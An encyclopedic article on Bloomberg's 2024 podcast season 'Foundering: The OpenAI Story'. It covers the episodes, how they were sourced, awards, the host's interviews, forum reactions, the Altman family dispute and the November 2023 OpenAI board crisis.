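# Reception and criticism of Ellen Huet's podcast season "Foundering: The OpenAI Story"

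## The 2024 season: what it says and how it was reported

*Foundering: The OpenAI Story* is a five-part narrative podcast that Bloomberg released in June 2024. Ellen Huet, a features writer for Bloomberg News and Bloomberg Businessweek, reported and hosted it. It covers OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, and focuses on the rise and character of its chief executive, Sam Altman.

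Huet also hosted the first season of *Foundering*, seven episodes released in 2020 about the office-rental company WeWork and its co-founder Adam Neumann. In 2018 she had investigated OneTaste, a company that promoted "orgasmic meditation", for Businessweek, and reported allegations of coercion and abusive labor practices. Other hosts presented the podcast's next three seasons, on TikTok, Amazon and the antivirus entrepreneur John McAfee, and Huet returned for the fifth, on OpenAI. Shawn Wen has been executive producer throughout. Huet writes on her website that she and Wen wrote the WeWork scripts together and teamed up again in 2024. Two Bloomberg colleagues, Rachel Metz and Shirin Ghaffary, contributed reporting and speak in the episodes.

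### OpenAI when the season came out

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the full range of human intellectual work, would benefit all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm that could take investment but capped investors' returns. The nonprofit's board kept control and could fire the chief executive. ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and reached 100 million users in two months. A year later the company was valued at $86 billion.

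In November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reported that by the following Monday more than 95 percent of the staff had signed a letter threatening to quit unless he came back. Altman was chief executive again within five days of his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had voted against him had lost their seats.

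Huet's episodes came out as that quarrel was starting up again. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who had voted with the other three directors, left the company, and the team he led on preventing AI disasters disbanded. In a podcast interview the same month, Helen Toner, one of the ousted directors, accused Altman of lying. The actress Scarlett Johansson complained that a new ChatGPT voice sounded like hers, although she had turned down Altman's request to use her voice. In early June a group of insiders at AI companies published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about the technology.

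### The episodes

Bloomberg released a trailer on May 30, the first two episodes on June 6, and the other three on the Thursdays that followed. Subscribers to Bloomberg's website could hear the whole season early. The five episodes total a little under three hours, based on the lengths in *Foundering*'s episode list.

Part 1, "The Most Silicon Valley Man Alive", runs 39 minutes and covers how Altman gained his power. Huet (2024), in *OpenAI Part 1*, examines his tendency to form close bonds with powerful people in Silicon Valley, who lent him their influence and money. She described these patrons in a June 14 interview with the technology podcaster Ed Zitron, a fierce critic of Altman (Zitron, 2024, *Sam Altman Is Dangerous To Silicon Valley*). She said the most important was Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, which funds and coaches start-ups. Altman joined its first group of founders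 at nineteen. Graham wrote that the teenager reminded him of the young Bill Gates, and in his widely read essays he held Altman up as a founder to imitate. When Graham had the chance to buy 4 percent of the payments company Stripe for $30,000, he gave half the stake to Altman. The investor Peter Thiel supplied millions of dollars for Altman to invest, and in 2014 Graham handed Y Combinator over to him. Elon Musk then pledged most of the money that started OpenAI, and after Musk left, Altman found a new backer in Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

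Much of this story is easy to check, because Graham published his admiration for Altman and Altman has talked about the Stripe stake. The claim that Graham saw a "hunger for power" in the nineteen-year-old, however, is Huet's interpretation. She also disagreed with some criticism of Altman. When Zitron called him non-technical, she replied that this was probably unfair, since Altman had trained as an engineer, and that his special skill was in relationships and deals.

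The second part, "Ilya Dreams of AGI" (35 minutes), covers OpenAI's early days. Huet (2024), in *OpenAI Part2*, describes about twenty researchers working from a couch, a kitchen counter and a bed in co-founder Greg Brockman's apartment. Her main source is Pieter Abbeel, a researcher who spent the first two years there. Altman and Musk visited about once a week, while Brockman ran the business side and Sutskever ran the research. One former employee told Huet, "We were doing random stuff and seeing what would happen." The team built a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube and bots that played the video game Dota 2, and over lunch they talked about saving humanity.

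The change came in 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural-network design behind ChatGPT. Sutskever had long suspected that progress would come from more data rather than a clever new technique, and Abbeel recalls that Sutskever saw the transformer's promise at once. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who once led research at an AI institute, tells Huet that the program that beat the world champion at Go could not play chess, whereas a model trained on an enormous body of text could give surprisingly good answers on almost any topic. He adds that he was among the experts who had not expected this.

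Success made OpenAI less open. Altman had told the journalist Steven Levy that its technology would be open source, meaning that anyone could inspect, change and share the code. Yet the company at first held back its language model GPT-2, citing the danger of misuse, and Altman later spoke only of technology "made available to everyone". Huet remarks that Google Search would also meet that definition. Her best evidence is an email Sutskever wrote months after the founding, arguing that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Huet concludes that OpenAI had planned from the beginning to keep its science to itself. The email is strong evidence that Sutskever intended this, but it does not by itself establish that the other founders had agreed. An OpenAI spokesperson told her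 that the mission had stayed the same but the tactics had needed to change.

The episode closes with two departures, and the evidence for them is uneven. Musk left in 2018 after a struggle for control in which, by Huet's account, he wanted to become chief executive, hold a majority of the equity and put OpenAI under Tesla. That list of demands comes from OpenAI, which Musk was by then suing. Ashlee Vance, a Bloomberg colleague and Musk's biographer, describes how Musk tends to behave in such fights and how unusual it was for him to lose one. The second departure is Altman's from Y Combinator. Huet reports that Graham lost confidence in him and flew in from Britain to ask him in person to step down. Her only source for this is unnamed, and the episode includes no comment from Graham.

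Now free to raise money, Altman set up the for-profit arm and secured $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. Huet treats the deal as a reversal for a lab that had presented itself as the antidote to the technology giants. Reid Hoffman, an early donor who sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft at the time, tells her it is naive to assume that a corporation must corrupt a mission. She grants that the deal may have been the most practical way forward, but concludes that OpenAI "often walked back its promises when it was convenient".

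Part 3, "Heaven and Hell, Part 1" (June 13, 32 minutes), covers the hopes and fears the technology aroused. In 2021 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with six colleagues to found a rival, Anthropic, with safety as its declared purpose. Huet (2024), in *OpenAI Part 3*, says their exit suggested a lack of trust in Altman, though she tells listeners she is reading "between the lines". The episode includes Amodei only in clips from other people's podcasts. In them he describes being frightened by GPT-2 and wanting an organization with safety principles "incorporated top to bottom", but he does not mention Altman.

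She then asks what it is like to believe that AI may soon kill everyone. Qiaochu Yuan, who came to that belief partly by reading Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential forecaster of AI catastrophe, tells her that he dropped out of a mathematics doctorate and chose not to open a retirement account. He also admits to a "very boyish desire to be a hero". Emily Bender, a computational linguist, argues that such scenarios draw attention and money away from present harms such as biased policing tools and data theft. She thinks the believers are sincere, but that the scenarios also work as advertising, because a system that might destroy the world must be powerful. Patrick House, a neuroscientist and author whom OpenAI hired in 2019 to write science fiction, suggests that an apocalypse myth is a proven way to motivate people. Huet herself says in Part 2 that OpenAI was "nowhere close to AGI" at the time.

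Huet admits that it is hard to say where Altman stands on this. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By 2023 he was telling audiences that AI would transform society and that the result would be good on balance. Huet acknowledges that he may have changed his mind. But she also notes that a moderate tone had become useful to him, and that people had complained to her in private that he talks "out of both sides of his mouth".

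The fourth part, "Heaven and Hell, Part 2" (June 20, 22 minutes), discusses universal basic income, regular cash payments to everyone without conditions, which Altman proposes for an economy in which AI has displaced workers. In 2016, while running Y Combinator, he started a study that eventually paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month. He also co-founded Worldcoin, which scans people's irises so that it can one day distribute such an income. Huet is struck that the same man offers both the technology that may take away people's work and the system that would support them, and she contrasts his promises with the poverty of his estranged sister, Annie Altman. The fifth part, "Beware the Ides of November" (June 27, 48 minutes), covers the board crisis and its aftermath and ends with Huet's verdict on Altman.

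### Who speaks, and who does not

Altman's voice runs through Parts 2 to 5, but he never speaks to Huet in them. She plays recordings of him testifying to Congress, speaking on stage at Bloomberg's conferences and at Davos, and appearing on Joe Rogan's and Lex Fridman's podcasts. In *The making of Sam Altman* (Jamali, 2024), Huet told Lily Jamali of the radio program Marketplace that she had spent months listening to such recordings. Altman had been in the public eye for almost two decades, she said, and she used the archive to hear how he had changed. She did not mention interviewing him herself. No OpenAI executive gives her an interview either. The company replied through a spokesperson, who answered the question about openness and disputed one account of Altman's dealings with the board. Huet (2024) says in *OpenAI Part 5* that the company did not answer a list of questions about the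 last episode.

The season also uses archive tape for most of the other principals. Toner's accusations come from *The TED AI Show*, and Sutskever appears in a TED talk and a documentary film. Apart from House, who had a contract there for a few months, Abbeel and Hoffman are the only people who spoke to Huet on the record in these four parts and had worked inside OpenAI or sat on its board. Both left before the board crisis, Abbeel to start his own company and Hoffman in early 2023. Etzioni, Bender and Yuan speak about the field, and Annie Altman about her family. The account of November 2023 therefore depends heavily on Metz and Ghaffary, who recount what they and their colleagues reported at the time.

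That reporting relies on anonymous sources. One told Bloomberg that Altman, while trying to remove Toner, had misrepresented another director as being on his side. Someone who knows Altman told Huet that he wants to be "world emperor". Huet told Zitron that people with complaints about Altman felt that making them publicly was not worth the risk. Toner has also said that people were afraid of retaliation. This is a believable reason for staying anonymous, but it leaves the audience unable to judge what grudges or interests the sources may have. Geoffrey Irving, a former employee, did criticize Altman under his own name, writing on Twitter during the crisis that Altman had lied to him on various occasions. He did not respond when Huet's team asked him to clarify.

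Some of the most solid parts of the season are based on documents, including the Sutskever email, Altman's 2015 blog post and, in Part 4, family emails that Huet says she looked through. For some scenes she relies on other outlets, which she credits. The tearful conversation in which Brockman's wife pleaded with Sutskever to change his mind comes from The Wall Street Journal, and the detail that Altman said he had stockpiled guns, gold and gas masks against disaster comes from a New Yorker profile.

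### "Should we trust this person?"

Huet asks this question in Part 1, and in Part 4 she calls it the key question of the series. When an interviewer at a Bloomberg conference in 2023 asked Altman why people should trust him, he said, "You shouldn't", and added that nobody should trust one company or one person with such powerful technology.

Near the end of Part 5, Huet answers that "Sam is slippery, especially when it comes to his words." In her view, one cannot be sure he means what he says. She argues this mainly from recordings. In 2023 Altman repeatedly told audiences that the board could fire him and that this was important. After the board did so, he told an interviewer at Davos that a body with such power must have "some accountability too". He had also said in 2023 that people deserved as much time as they wanted to ask him questions, but at Davos he interrupted when the interviewer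 asked a colleague of his about the crisis, and called the subject a soap opera. Huet also cites the conditions he attached to helping his sister, Johansson's complaint, and the nonprofit directors' loss of their seats after they used the power OpenAI had given them.

Huet's verdict on Altman is milder than the trailer text for Bloomberg's *Foundering*, which referred to "persistent allegations of being manipulative, deceitful, and power hungry", and milder than Toner's charge that he lied outright to his directors. Huet reports that charge and plainly takes it seriously, but in her own voice she asserts only that his assurances are unreliable. Her best evidence for this is his own public statements, set side by side. She told Jamali that she had wanted a "nuanced character study", and that the habit she was describing is subtle and "kind of hard to catch".

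## Awards, interviews and forum discussion, 2024–2025

The Society for Advancing Business Editing and Writing (SABEW), a US association of business journalists, gave the season an honorable mention in the audio category of its awards for 2024. The judges' two-paragraph comment is the fullest published judgement of the season. No newspaper or podcast critic appears to have published a full-length review.

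### Two prizes

In SABEW's *2024 Best in Business Honorees*, the judges praised Huet and Wen for a "compelling, warts-and-all portrait of a complex character". They assumed that most people knew Altman, if at all, as someone Elon Musk dislikes and as the man who lost his job and got it back within a week. They liked that the two journalists had done more than talk to each other and had gone to people who knew Altman in his formative years, including his high school teacher and the investor who backed his first company when he was nineteen. To them, Altman came across as an entrepreneur who "made big promises, then often failed to deliver", with a knack for making powerful friends and alienating influential rivals.

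The judges were right to see a strength in the fact that several people who knew Altman when he was young speak in the season under their own names. They did not discuss its reliance on anonymous sources for the events of November 2023. On other points they went further than Huet, who complains that OpenAI walked back its promises when it suited the company and that Altman's assurances are unreliable, which is not quite the same as failing to deliver.

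They also wrote that by the end listeners understand what turned the board against Altman and why Musk "can't stand the guy". Huet was less sure about the board's reasons. When Zitron remarked in June 2024 that nobody really knew why the directors had fired Altman, she agreed that the lack of a clear answer was surprising. She said Toner had recently given more detail, but there might be no neat answer, only a "murky, multifaceted, multi voiced" one. By then she had finished the season, and Bloomberg's subscribers could already hear the last part. The season's list of Musk's demands comes from OpenAI, his opponent in court.

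The Washington Post won first place in the category for a single episode, "The FBI called. Then she got scammed." In it, Charla Freeland and Michelle Singletary told how an 80-year-old woman lost $600,000 to a swindler posing as an FBI agent. The judges admired the episode's original reporting and its several points of view, including those of the victim, financial institutions and lawmakers.

The contest drew 1,036 entries from 149 news organizations, according to SABEW's *2024 Best in Business Awards*. Among podcasts from large newsrooms, the judges honored only the Post's episode and Huet's season. Bloomberg received eight awards and four honorable mentions in total that year. Huet and Wen had done better with their WeWork season, which Huet says won first place in SABEW's audio category. But the two seasons faced different competitors, so their placings are a poor guide to which is better.

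The second award came from the New York Festivals, an international competition for radio and podcasts. In the 2025 contest, Bloomberg won a Silver Tower for the season in the current-affairs section of the documentary awards. New York Festivals (2025) shortlisted the season on March 19 and announced the winners on May 22. Two other Bloomberg productions, *Elon, Inc.* and a series from *Odd Lots*, won Gold that year.

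After the ceremony, New York Festivals (2025) said the jury had more than 200 producers, directors, writers and other media professionals, although its shortlist announcement had given the number as 100. The listed judging criteria were production values, creativity, content presentation, direction, writing, achievement of purpose and audience suitability, and did not include accuracy.

Newsrooms submitted their own work to both contests, and people in the same trade compared the entries. The results are decent evidence that other professionals thought the season well made and, in SABEW's case, well reported, but they do not show whether an unnamed source was right about Altman.

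### Huet on other people's programs

On June 5, the day before the first two episodes came out, David Gura interviewed Huet on Bloomberg's podcast *The Big Take*. The 43-minute episode, *New Details About Sam Altman's Past and What They Mean for OpenAI* (2024), promoted the season, so it is not evidence of how outsiders received her work.

Huet also spoke to two interviewers from outside the company, Jamali of Marketplace and Zitron of the podcast *Better Offline*. Zitron works in public relations and regards the AI boom as a bubble. He used Huet's reporting to build his own argument and pressed it on her in the interview, so her answers show how much of it she accepted.

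Part of that argument appeared in print the same week. In *Silicon Valley's False Prophet*, Zitron called an article Huet wrote about Altman for Bloomberg "stunning" and used it to criticize Altman. Huet had quoted Altman's admirers, including one who called him "the Michael Jordan of listening". Zitron found these tributes laughable because nobody explained what Altman had done to earn them. He wrote that he could not find a single story of Altman's remarkable mind solving a problem.

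Zitron also used a podcast Huet had found, in which Emmett Shear, who was in Y Combinator's first group of founders with Altman, recalled his surprise that Altman could close deals with the phone company Boost Mobile without an actual product. Zitron added reporting from The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post and concluded that Altman was a manipulator whose "only real superpower" was nepotism.

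Huet used the word "superpower" quite differently on the show. She said someone who knew Altman when he was younger had told her that his superpower was working out who was in charge, or who could best help him, and then charming that person into helping. She added that this was arguably a very good skill for building a big company, and that OpenAI had obviously done well commercially so far. She also had an answer to the complaint in Zitron's essay. Many people had told her that five minutes on the phone with Altman had solved their problem, because he knew exactly whom to call.

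Huet and Zitron agreed on most of the facts of Altman's rise, including Graham's patronage, Thiel's money and the early stake in Stripe, but disagreed about whether his gift for making connections counted as an ability. Zitron considered it a substitute for ability and took Altman's success as proof that the people who fund technology no longer understand how anyone builds it. Huet thought the gift was real and had earned Altman his position, and that this made it more important to ask how far he could be trusted with the power it had brought him.

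Huet was also careful on smaller points. When Zitron wondered where the young Altman had found $15,000 for his share of the Stripe investment, she guessed that the money had not been hard for him to raise, but said she did not know. When he asked whether anyone in the industry was against Altman, she first said that people were often impressed by his accomplishments, then described their private complaints.

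Zitron pressed Huet hardest on what he called the gulf between Altman's promises and what ChatGPT could do. She asked what exactly he meant, then turned from Altman to the industry, where extreme predictions of extinction or limitless abundance had become normal. She had covered WeWork, whose declared mission was to "elevate the world's consciousness", but she thought talk of galaxies of human flourishing was on another scale. She said such talk gave people a strong reason to work on AI and a way to feel powerful.

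Zitron replied that Altman sounded like a propagandist who would promise one thing one day and warn of the opposite the next. Huet partly agreed, and placed Altman between the people who expect AI to kill everyone and the "effective accelerationists", who want to develop it as fast as possible. She also thought he was smart enough to know that a grandiose forecast makes a compelling story. But she said that telling such stories to investors, employees and customers is often a chief executive's job, and that Altman was good at it.

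In a monologue at the end of the episode, Zitron predicted a crash that he said only the arrival of AGI within a year could prevent. He doubted that OpenAI had even three quarters left, but it was still operating when that period ended in early 2025. The blogger Dan Luu later reviewed Zitron's forecasts in detail in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, including those from a November 2024 talk that Luu discusses under the heading "Meta, Google, and Microsoft are dying".

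Huet made none of these predictions. She was more cautious than he was about whether Altman's talent for deals could sustain a large business, and her view has held up better. His failed forecast does not settle whether Altman is honest, and Huet's evidence on that is separate.

### The AI-safety forums

Zitron also said that the AI insiders who had just published their open letter were afraid of a computer coming alive and killing them, when they should have been afraid of Altman. Huet did not take a side on that. She told him that she was personally interested in the psychology of the AI industry, and that the belief in imminent doom was real, even if some people might scoff at it. In her experience of San Francisco, even people deep in the technology were unsure whether it would turn out well.

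The season seems to have drawn little response from people who do hold that belief. There appears to be no review of it on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI catastrophe takes place, or in the newsletter of Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long roundups of AI news. No one seems to have published an assessment of how Part 3 presents the risk of extinction, either.

Huet closes that episode by saying that people worry too little about slow harms such as misinformation and racial bias and too much about dramatic ones, and that this "may be why the AI industry has been telling us disaster stories". Her suggestion concerns why people tell such stories, but the danger could be real whatever their motives. Bloomberg also used the prospect of disaster to promote the season, promising listeners "feuds, betrayals, billionaires, and the extinction of humanity…. maybe?" in the trailer text.

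One LessWrong user used the season as a source for *Sam Altman’s sister claims Sam sexually abused her*, an eleven-part compilation about allegations that Altman and his family deny. The user first posted the compilation in October 2023, eight months before the season came out, and has expanded it since. Its tenth part reproduces a passage from Part 4 of the podcast in which Huet says she asked Altman, his siblings and their mother for comment, and then gives the mother's reply.

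The compiler begins with the long family statement that Altman posted in January 2025, then cites two earlier replies, one given to the journalist Elizabeth Weil in 2023 and one included in Huet's episode. The episode is a good source for this kind of record because it preserves a dated, on-the-record statement. The compiler does not discuss the quality of Huet's reporting there.

Readers in these circles do take an interest in popular retellings of Altman's story. The EA Forum is the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which counts AI risk among its main causes. *New Business Wars podcast season on Sam Altman and OpenAI*, a post there, alerted users to a rival narrative podcast from Wondery. The post is little more than a listening notice, saying that *Business Wars* had by then made 93 short series about corporate rivalries and that the first episode of the new one covered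 the tensions that led to Altman's firing.

Another post, *New video from AI in Context*, presented a film about the board crisis made for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in the same movement. One commenter, who said they had sometimes hated the group's videos, found this one gripping and praised its cuts between the boardroom drama and flashbacks. They also valued it for illustrating "the kinds of headwinds people trying to put goodness first will face" when they intervene in AI. The commenter thus saw the events of November 2023 as a lesson for would-be reformers, while Huet had presented them as evidence about Sam Altman's character.

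## The portrayal of Sam Altman and the replies from his side

In June 2024 Huet described the season to Zitron as "a character study of Sam Altman". She said she focused on him because he held a great deal of power, his board had accused him of a lack of candor, and she wanted listeners to think about "checks and balances" on companies like his. In July she told Jamali that the attempt to remove Altman had only increased his control of OpenAI. If she is right, his character matters because little else limits what he can do with the company.

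The season follows Altman's habits for three hours, so listeners may attribute to his personality changes that money and competition would have produced anyway. Huet allows for this in places, such as in her discussion of the Microsoft deal. But near the end of Part 5, she presents OpenAI's drift from its nonprofit beginnings and Altman's broken assurances as parts of a single pattern. According to OpenAI, Musk had wanted to put the lab under Tesla, so OpenAI could have turned toward business without Altman.

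### Deflected questions

Huet treats Altman's handling of unwelcome questions as one of her best clues about him. She told Jamali that such a moment may last only thirty seconds but reveals "something really key", his ability to take over a conversation and steer it. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2023, the journalist Emily Chang asked him about his public quarrel with Musk. Altman replied that mostly people like her asked about it, and that most others asked about the technology. When she pressed him, he offered to spend the rest of the session on Musk if that was the most important topic. In an interview taped beforehand, he had told her that the quarrel was not among the hundred most important things happening in AI. Huet calls Altman "a scold" and hears a rebuke in these replies, that high-minded people ask about the science while petty ones ask about Musk.

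The tape supports Huet's description of Altman as scolding, but it is less clear that he shuts questions down. Huet says that in a Davos interview in January 2024, Altman "jumped in and blocked" a question to Anna Makanju, an OpenAI executive, about the five days of the board crisis. In the recording she plays, Altman first says that Makanju "can clearly answer this if she wants to". He then asks whether the soap opera is really what they want to spend their time on, and after some back and forth Makanju does begin to answer. Another of Huet's examples is weaker. In March 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman jokingly asked whether OpenAI was holding Sutskever hostage in a secret nuclear facility, and Altman said that questions about Sutskever were for Sutskever. Altman may have been evasive, or he may just have been discreet about discussing an employee in public.

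Huet's criticism is that Altman avoided questions after promising to answer them. In 2023 he said it would be "super unreasonable" not to answer questions, but a few months later he was telling interviewers that theirs were not worth the time. Listeners can check this contrast without relying on her judgment of his tone. She does not compare him with other chief executives, many of whom also avoid talking about personnel and feuds.

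Elsewhere she often relies on tone. She notices Altman's "aw shucks" manner when he says he would rather be at the office, and the friendly effect of his all-lowercase tweets. She thinks his habit of mentioning that he owns no OpenAI shares helps him sound unthreatening, but she also credits him with being "somewhat earnest" about it. A skeptical listener could object that she treats candor as image-building and evasion as control, and that it is hard to imagine anything he could have said on a stage that would have counted in his favor.

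Altman's remark to Chang, made a year before the season, was a complaint about this kind of journalism. Zitron instead complained in his closing monologue that nobody asks Altman properly technical questions, such as how to get from generative AI to AGI, or keeps pressing him when he waffles. He did not aim this at Huet, whose reporting he called "excellent", and he did not tell her she had been too soft, although he himself called Altman a con artist. Huet had only recordings of Altman for Parts 2 to 5, so she could not press him on anything.

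### Unconditional income and Annie Altman's rent

The season's longest test of Altman's sincerity is about money. Part 3 opens on Maui, where Huet drives Annie Altman, his youngest sibling, past places where she has lived. Some are cabins down dirt roads, and Annie counts five or six homes that had no running water. She moved 22 times in one year. Huet then cuts to Altman on his 2023 speaking tour, saying that the world should not have poverty and that food, health care and a place to live will be basic human rights in fifty years.

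By Annie's account in Huet's fourth episode, her troubles began after their father died suddenly in 2018. Tendonitis in her ankle made it hard to work standing up, so she quit her job, and her money from his life insurance ran out after a year. She sold furniture to pay the rent. She says her mother refused to help her, and that Altman then refused too because their mother wanted him to. In late 2019 she turned to sex work, which she describes as a last resort.

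Altman and the family gave Annie money at times, but she says it came with heavy conditions. At one point Altman wanted her to go back on Zoloft, an antidepressant she had first taken as a teenager. In an email she forwarded to Huet, he offered to cover her rent and medical costs if she shared her bank statements and let him and their mother join some of her therapy sessions. In 2022 he offered to buy her a house. She turned him down because the house would not be in her name and she saw the offer as another attempt to control her. Huet acknowledges that the refusal "may sound illogical".

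Huet infers that Altman recommends unconditional money for the whole world but set conditions when his own sister needed it. She words this carefully at the end of Part 4, saying that he "didn't come through for her in the way she needed". In Part 5, she reduces the charge to one sentence in a list of occasions when his actions did not match his words. There she mentions the conditions but not the house or the family's explanation.

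Huet told Jamali that the team thought hard about how much of Annie's story to include, and she says on air that she went back and forth over using it at all. She argues that it belongs because Annie's life shows the kind of insecurity that basic income, Altman's remedy for lost jobs, is supposed to cure. Annie says she would never have lived with one particular man if she had had a security deposit in the bank. Sex work also left her without pay stubs, which limited the leases she could get and kept her housing unstable.

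To check Annie's account, Huet read supporting emails and documents, drove to many of the places where Annie had lived and met people who had lived with her. She also tells listeners that she had sometimes doubted "some unrelated things" Annie told her, though she does not say what they were. Her checks provide good evidence of how Annie was living and, because of the forwarded email, of at least some of the terms, but much less evidence of the family's motives.

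### The family's answers

Huet asked Altman, his brothers and their mother for comment on Part 4, and only their mother, Connie Gibstine, gave a statement. She said that the family loved Annie, had offered her financial help over the years and still did. She called it "extraordinarily difficult" to support a relative with mental health struggles "without enabling self destructive behavior". Gibstine did not deny setting conditions, and her last point is a reason for having them. But Huet reads the statement early in the episode, after Annie's complaint that her mother disapproved of her choice of career, so listeners hear the family's best answer before they learn about the bank statements or the therapy sessions. In the interview with Jamali, Huet summarized the family's position, that this was a complicated private matter, and said she thought that was "also true".

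A second reply concerns a phone call in which Annie remembers telling Altman that she had started doing sex work and hearing him answer "good". Someone close to Altman told Huet that he remembers the conversation differently, but the episode does not include his version, so listeners have little basis for judging anyone by the call.

Altman gave a revealing answer in an email to his sister Annie, which he had not written for the podcast. He sent it in September 2023, on the eve of Yom Kippur and the day before New York magazine published a profile of him for which Elizabeth Weil had interviewed Annie. He asked for Annie's forgiveness and said he should have kept sending her money without conditions and had "made the wrong call". He explained that he had wanted to let their mother drive the decisions, had seen how much stress Annie was causing her, and had thought Annie needed medical help.

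Annie thought the timing was revealing, since the magazine had already contacted Altman to check facts and his email did not mention the article. Altman said he was writing because of Yom Kippur, a customary time to ask forgiveness. Whatever his motive, he conceded that he had set conditions and that there was something wrong with setting them. This is the point that matters most to Huet's argument, and she does not have to rely on Annie's word for it.

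The family gave a fuller account in January 2025, seven months after the season, in a statement that *Sam Altman’s sister claims Sam sexually abused her* reproduces. Altman, his mother and his brothers wrote that they had given Annie monthly support, paid bills directly, covered her rent and helped her look for work, following professional advice. They had also proposed buying a house for her through a trust, so that she would have somewhere secure to live but could not sell it right away. This appears to be the offer Annie described to Huet as being allowed to live in a house that belonged to Altman or his lawyer. Both sides therefore agree that she would not have had full control of the house, which the family saw as protection and Annie saw as a way of keeping power over her.

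The family added that Annie receives monthly support through their late father's estate and that they expect this to continue for life. Part 4 mentions his life insurance but no payments from the estate. The family gave no dates or amounts, so it is unclear whether she was receiving this money when she was selling her furniture.

The family did not mention the podcast in the 2025 statement. OpenAI appears to have made no public comment on the season after its release. Before the release, a spokesperson told Huet that her account of Altman's private lobbying against Toner "significantly differs" from his recollection of those conversations.

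### From a family quarrel to public promises

No one in Part 4 argues that Altman can consistently support giving the public cash with no questions asked and believe that his sister needs treatment first, but a defender could make that argument. A universal income is unconditional partly because whoever pays it cannot look into millions of lives, whereas a brother may know a great deal about his sister's life. The case for basic income also does not depend on the generosity of its advocates.

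A good reply on Huet's side starts from another common argument for unconditional cash, that people in need usually know better than the donor what to spend it on. Someone who believed that would have little reason to ask for bank statements, and Altman comes close to admitting this in his apology. Huet makes a stronger argument before Annie's story begins. She says Altman proposes to end poverty "through systems overseen by him", and that requires a huge amount of trust from the public. Anyone who might one day live on such payments has reason to wonder how he behaves when he controls money that someone else needs.

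Huet reports that the basic-income study Altman started at Y Combinator went on to make its monthly payments, but she does not weigh this against the conditions he set for Annie. The study had published rules, so it is a better guide to how he would run another program than a family arrangement is, especially one in which the relatives say they were acting on professional advice about an illness.

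Annie's story is even weaker evidence of whether Altman is fit to run an AI company. Huet ends Part 4 by going straight from Annie to the directors who "decided they didn't trust him", as if the two cases were alike. But Annie complained that her brother used money to control her, while the directors complained of deception. The evidence about his dealings with the directors is much more relevant to how he runs OpenAI.

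Some listeners may also find the episode intrusive, though Annie chose to speak, had already talked to New York magazine and makes her own podcast. She told Huet she feared that reporters would decide she was crazy and ignore her, and letting her speak at length was a decent response. Gibstine's position was harder, because she could not explain the family's conduct without publicly discussing her daughter's mental health.

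### The abuse allegations

Parts 3, 4 and 5 do not mention Annie Altman's most serious allegation, which she had been making publicly since 2021, that Sam Altman sexually abused her when she was a child. He denies it. She sued him in federal court in Missouri in January 2025 (Hetzner, 2025, *Sam Altman’s sister has taken her graphic claims he sexually abused her*), and the family called her claims "utterly untrue". In March 2026 Judge Zachary Bluestone dismissed the suit because it was filed too late, but let her refile (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Sam Altman Sister’s Abuse Claims Against Him Dismissed for Now*). On October 20 he dismissed the case because she had refused to appear for an independent medical examination despite warnings (Reuters, 2026, *US judge dismisses Sam Altman’s sister’s sexual abuse lawsuit*). Neither ruling decided whether the allegations are true.

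Huet does not explain the omission in those episodes. Leaving the accusation out kept her argument on money and housing, where she had documents and could visit the places. It also gave listeners an incomplete account of the estrangement, which she told Jamali was only partly about Annie's financial problems. Listeners who knew of the accusation might have thought worse of Altman, or seen another reason why he and his sister could not agree on terms.

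## The board crisis in the season and in later accounts, 2025–2026

Part 5 begins in October 2023, when Toner, an AI policy researcher, co-wrote a paper that presented Anthropic as more careful than OpenAI about releasing its systems. Huet calls the comments "pretty benign" but says they upset Altman. He went from one director to another looking for support to remove Toner, and told some of them that others already agreed. The directors felt manipulated and decided to remove Altman instead.

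Huet presents the quarrel over the paper as one episode in a longer pattern that had led the directors to lose trust in Altman. Sutskever and Toner talked, two other directors joined them, and the four secretly planned to dismiss him because they suspected he would outmaneuver them if he knew. They kept the plan from Brockman, the company's president and a fellow director, because he was Altman's closest ally. They told Microsoft a few minutes before they told Altman.

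On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever texted Altman asking to talk at noon the next day. Altman joined the video call from Las Vegas, and Sutskever told him he was fired. Within half an hour, the directors also told Brockman he was off the board, and he soon resigned from the company. The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive.

Investors and employees spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow them. Sutskever called a staff meeting that day, but hardly anyone came. At about 1:30 on Monday morning a group of employees drafted the letter threatening to quit. Huet says so many signed partly out of loyalty and partly because of money. OpenAI had been about to let employees sell some of their shares, and some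 investors were saying they might not go ahead without Altman. Once most people had signed, the rest were under pressure to do the same. By Monday morning Sutskever had also signed and announced that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday night. Ghaffary says Altman came back "stronger than ever", with the staff behind him, a place waiting at Microsoft and a new board he had helped select. Huet adds that his enemies had been "cast out", which is not quite right because Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, kept his seat. Altman stayed off the board until March 2024. But later events mostly support Ghaffary's judgement. In May 2026 Altman was still running OpenAI, by then valued at $852 billion, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*.

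### What was public by June 2024

Much of this story was already known when the episode came out. The newsletter Transformer noted in May 2024 that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal had already reported on Altman's misleading campaign against Toner. Part 5 seems to add mainly the OpenAI spokesperson's reply about that campaign and Huet's interview with the former director Reid Hoffman.

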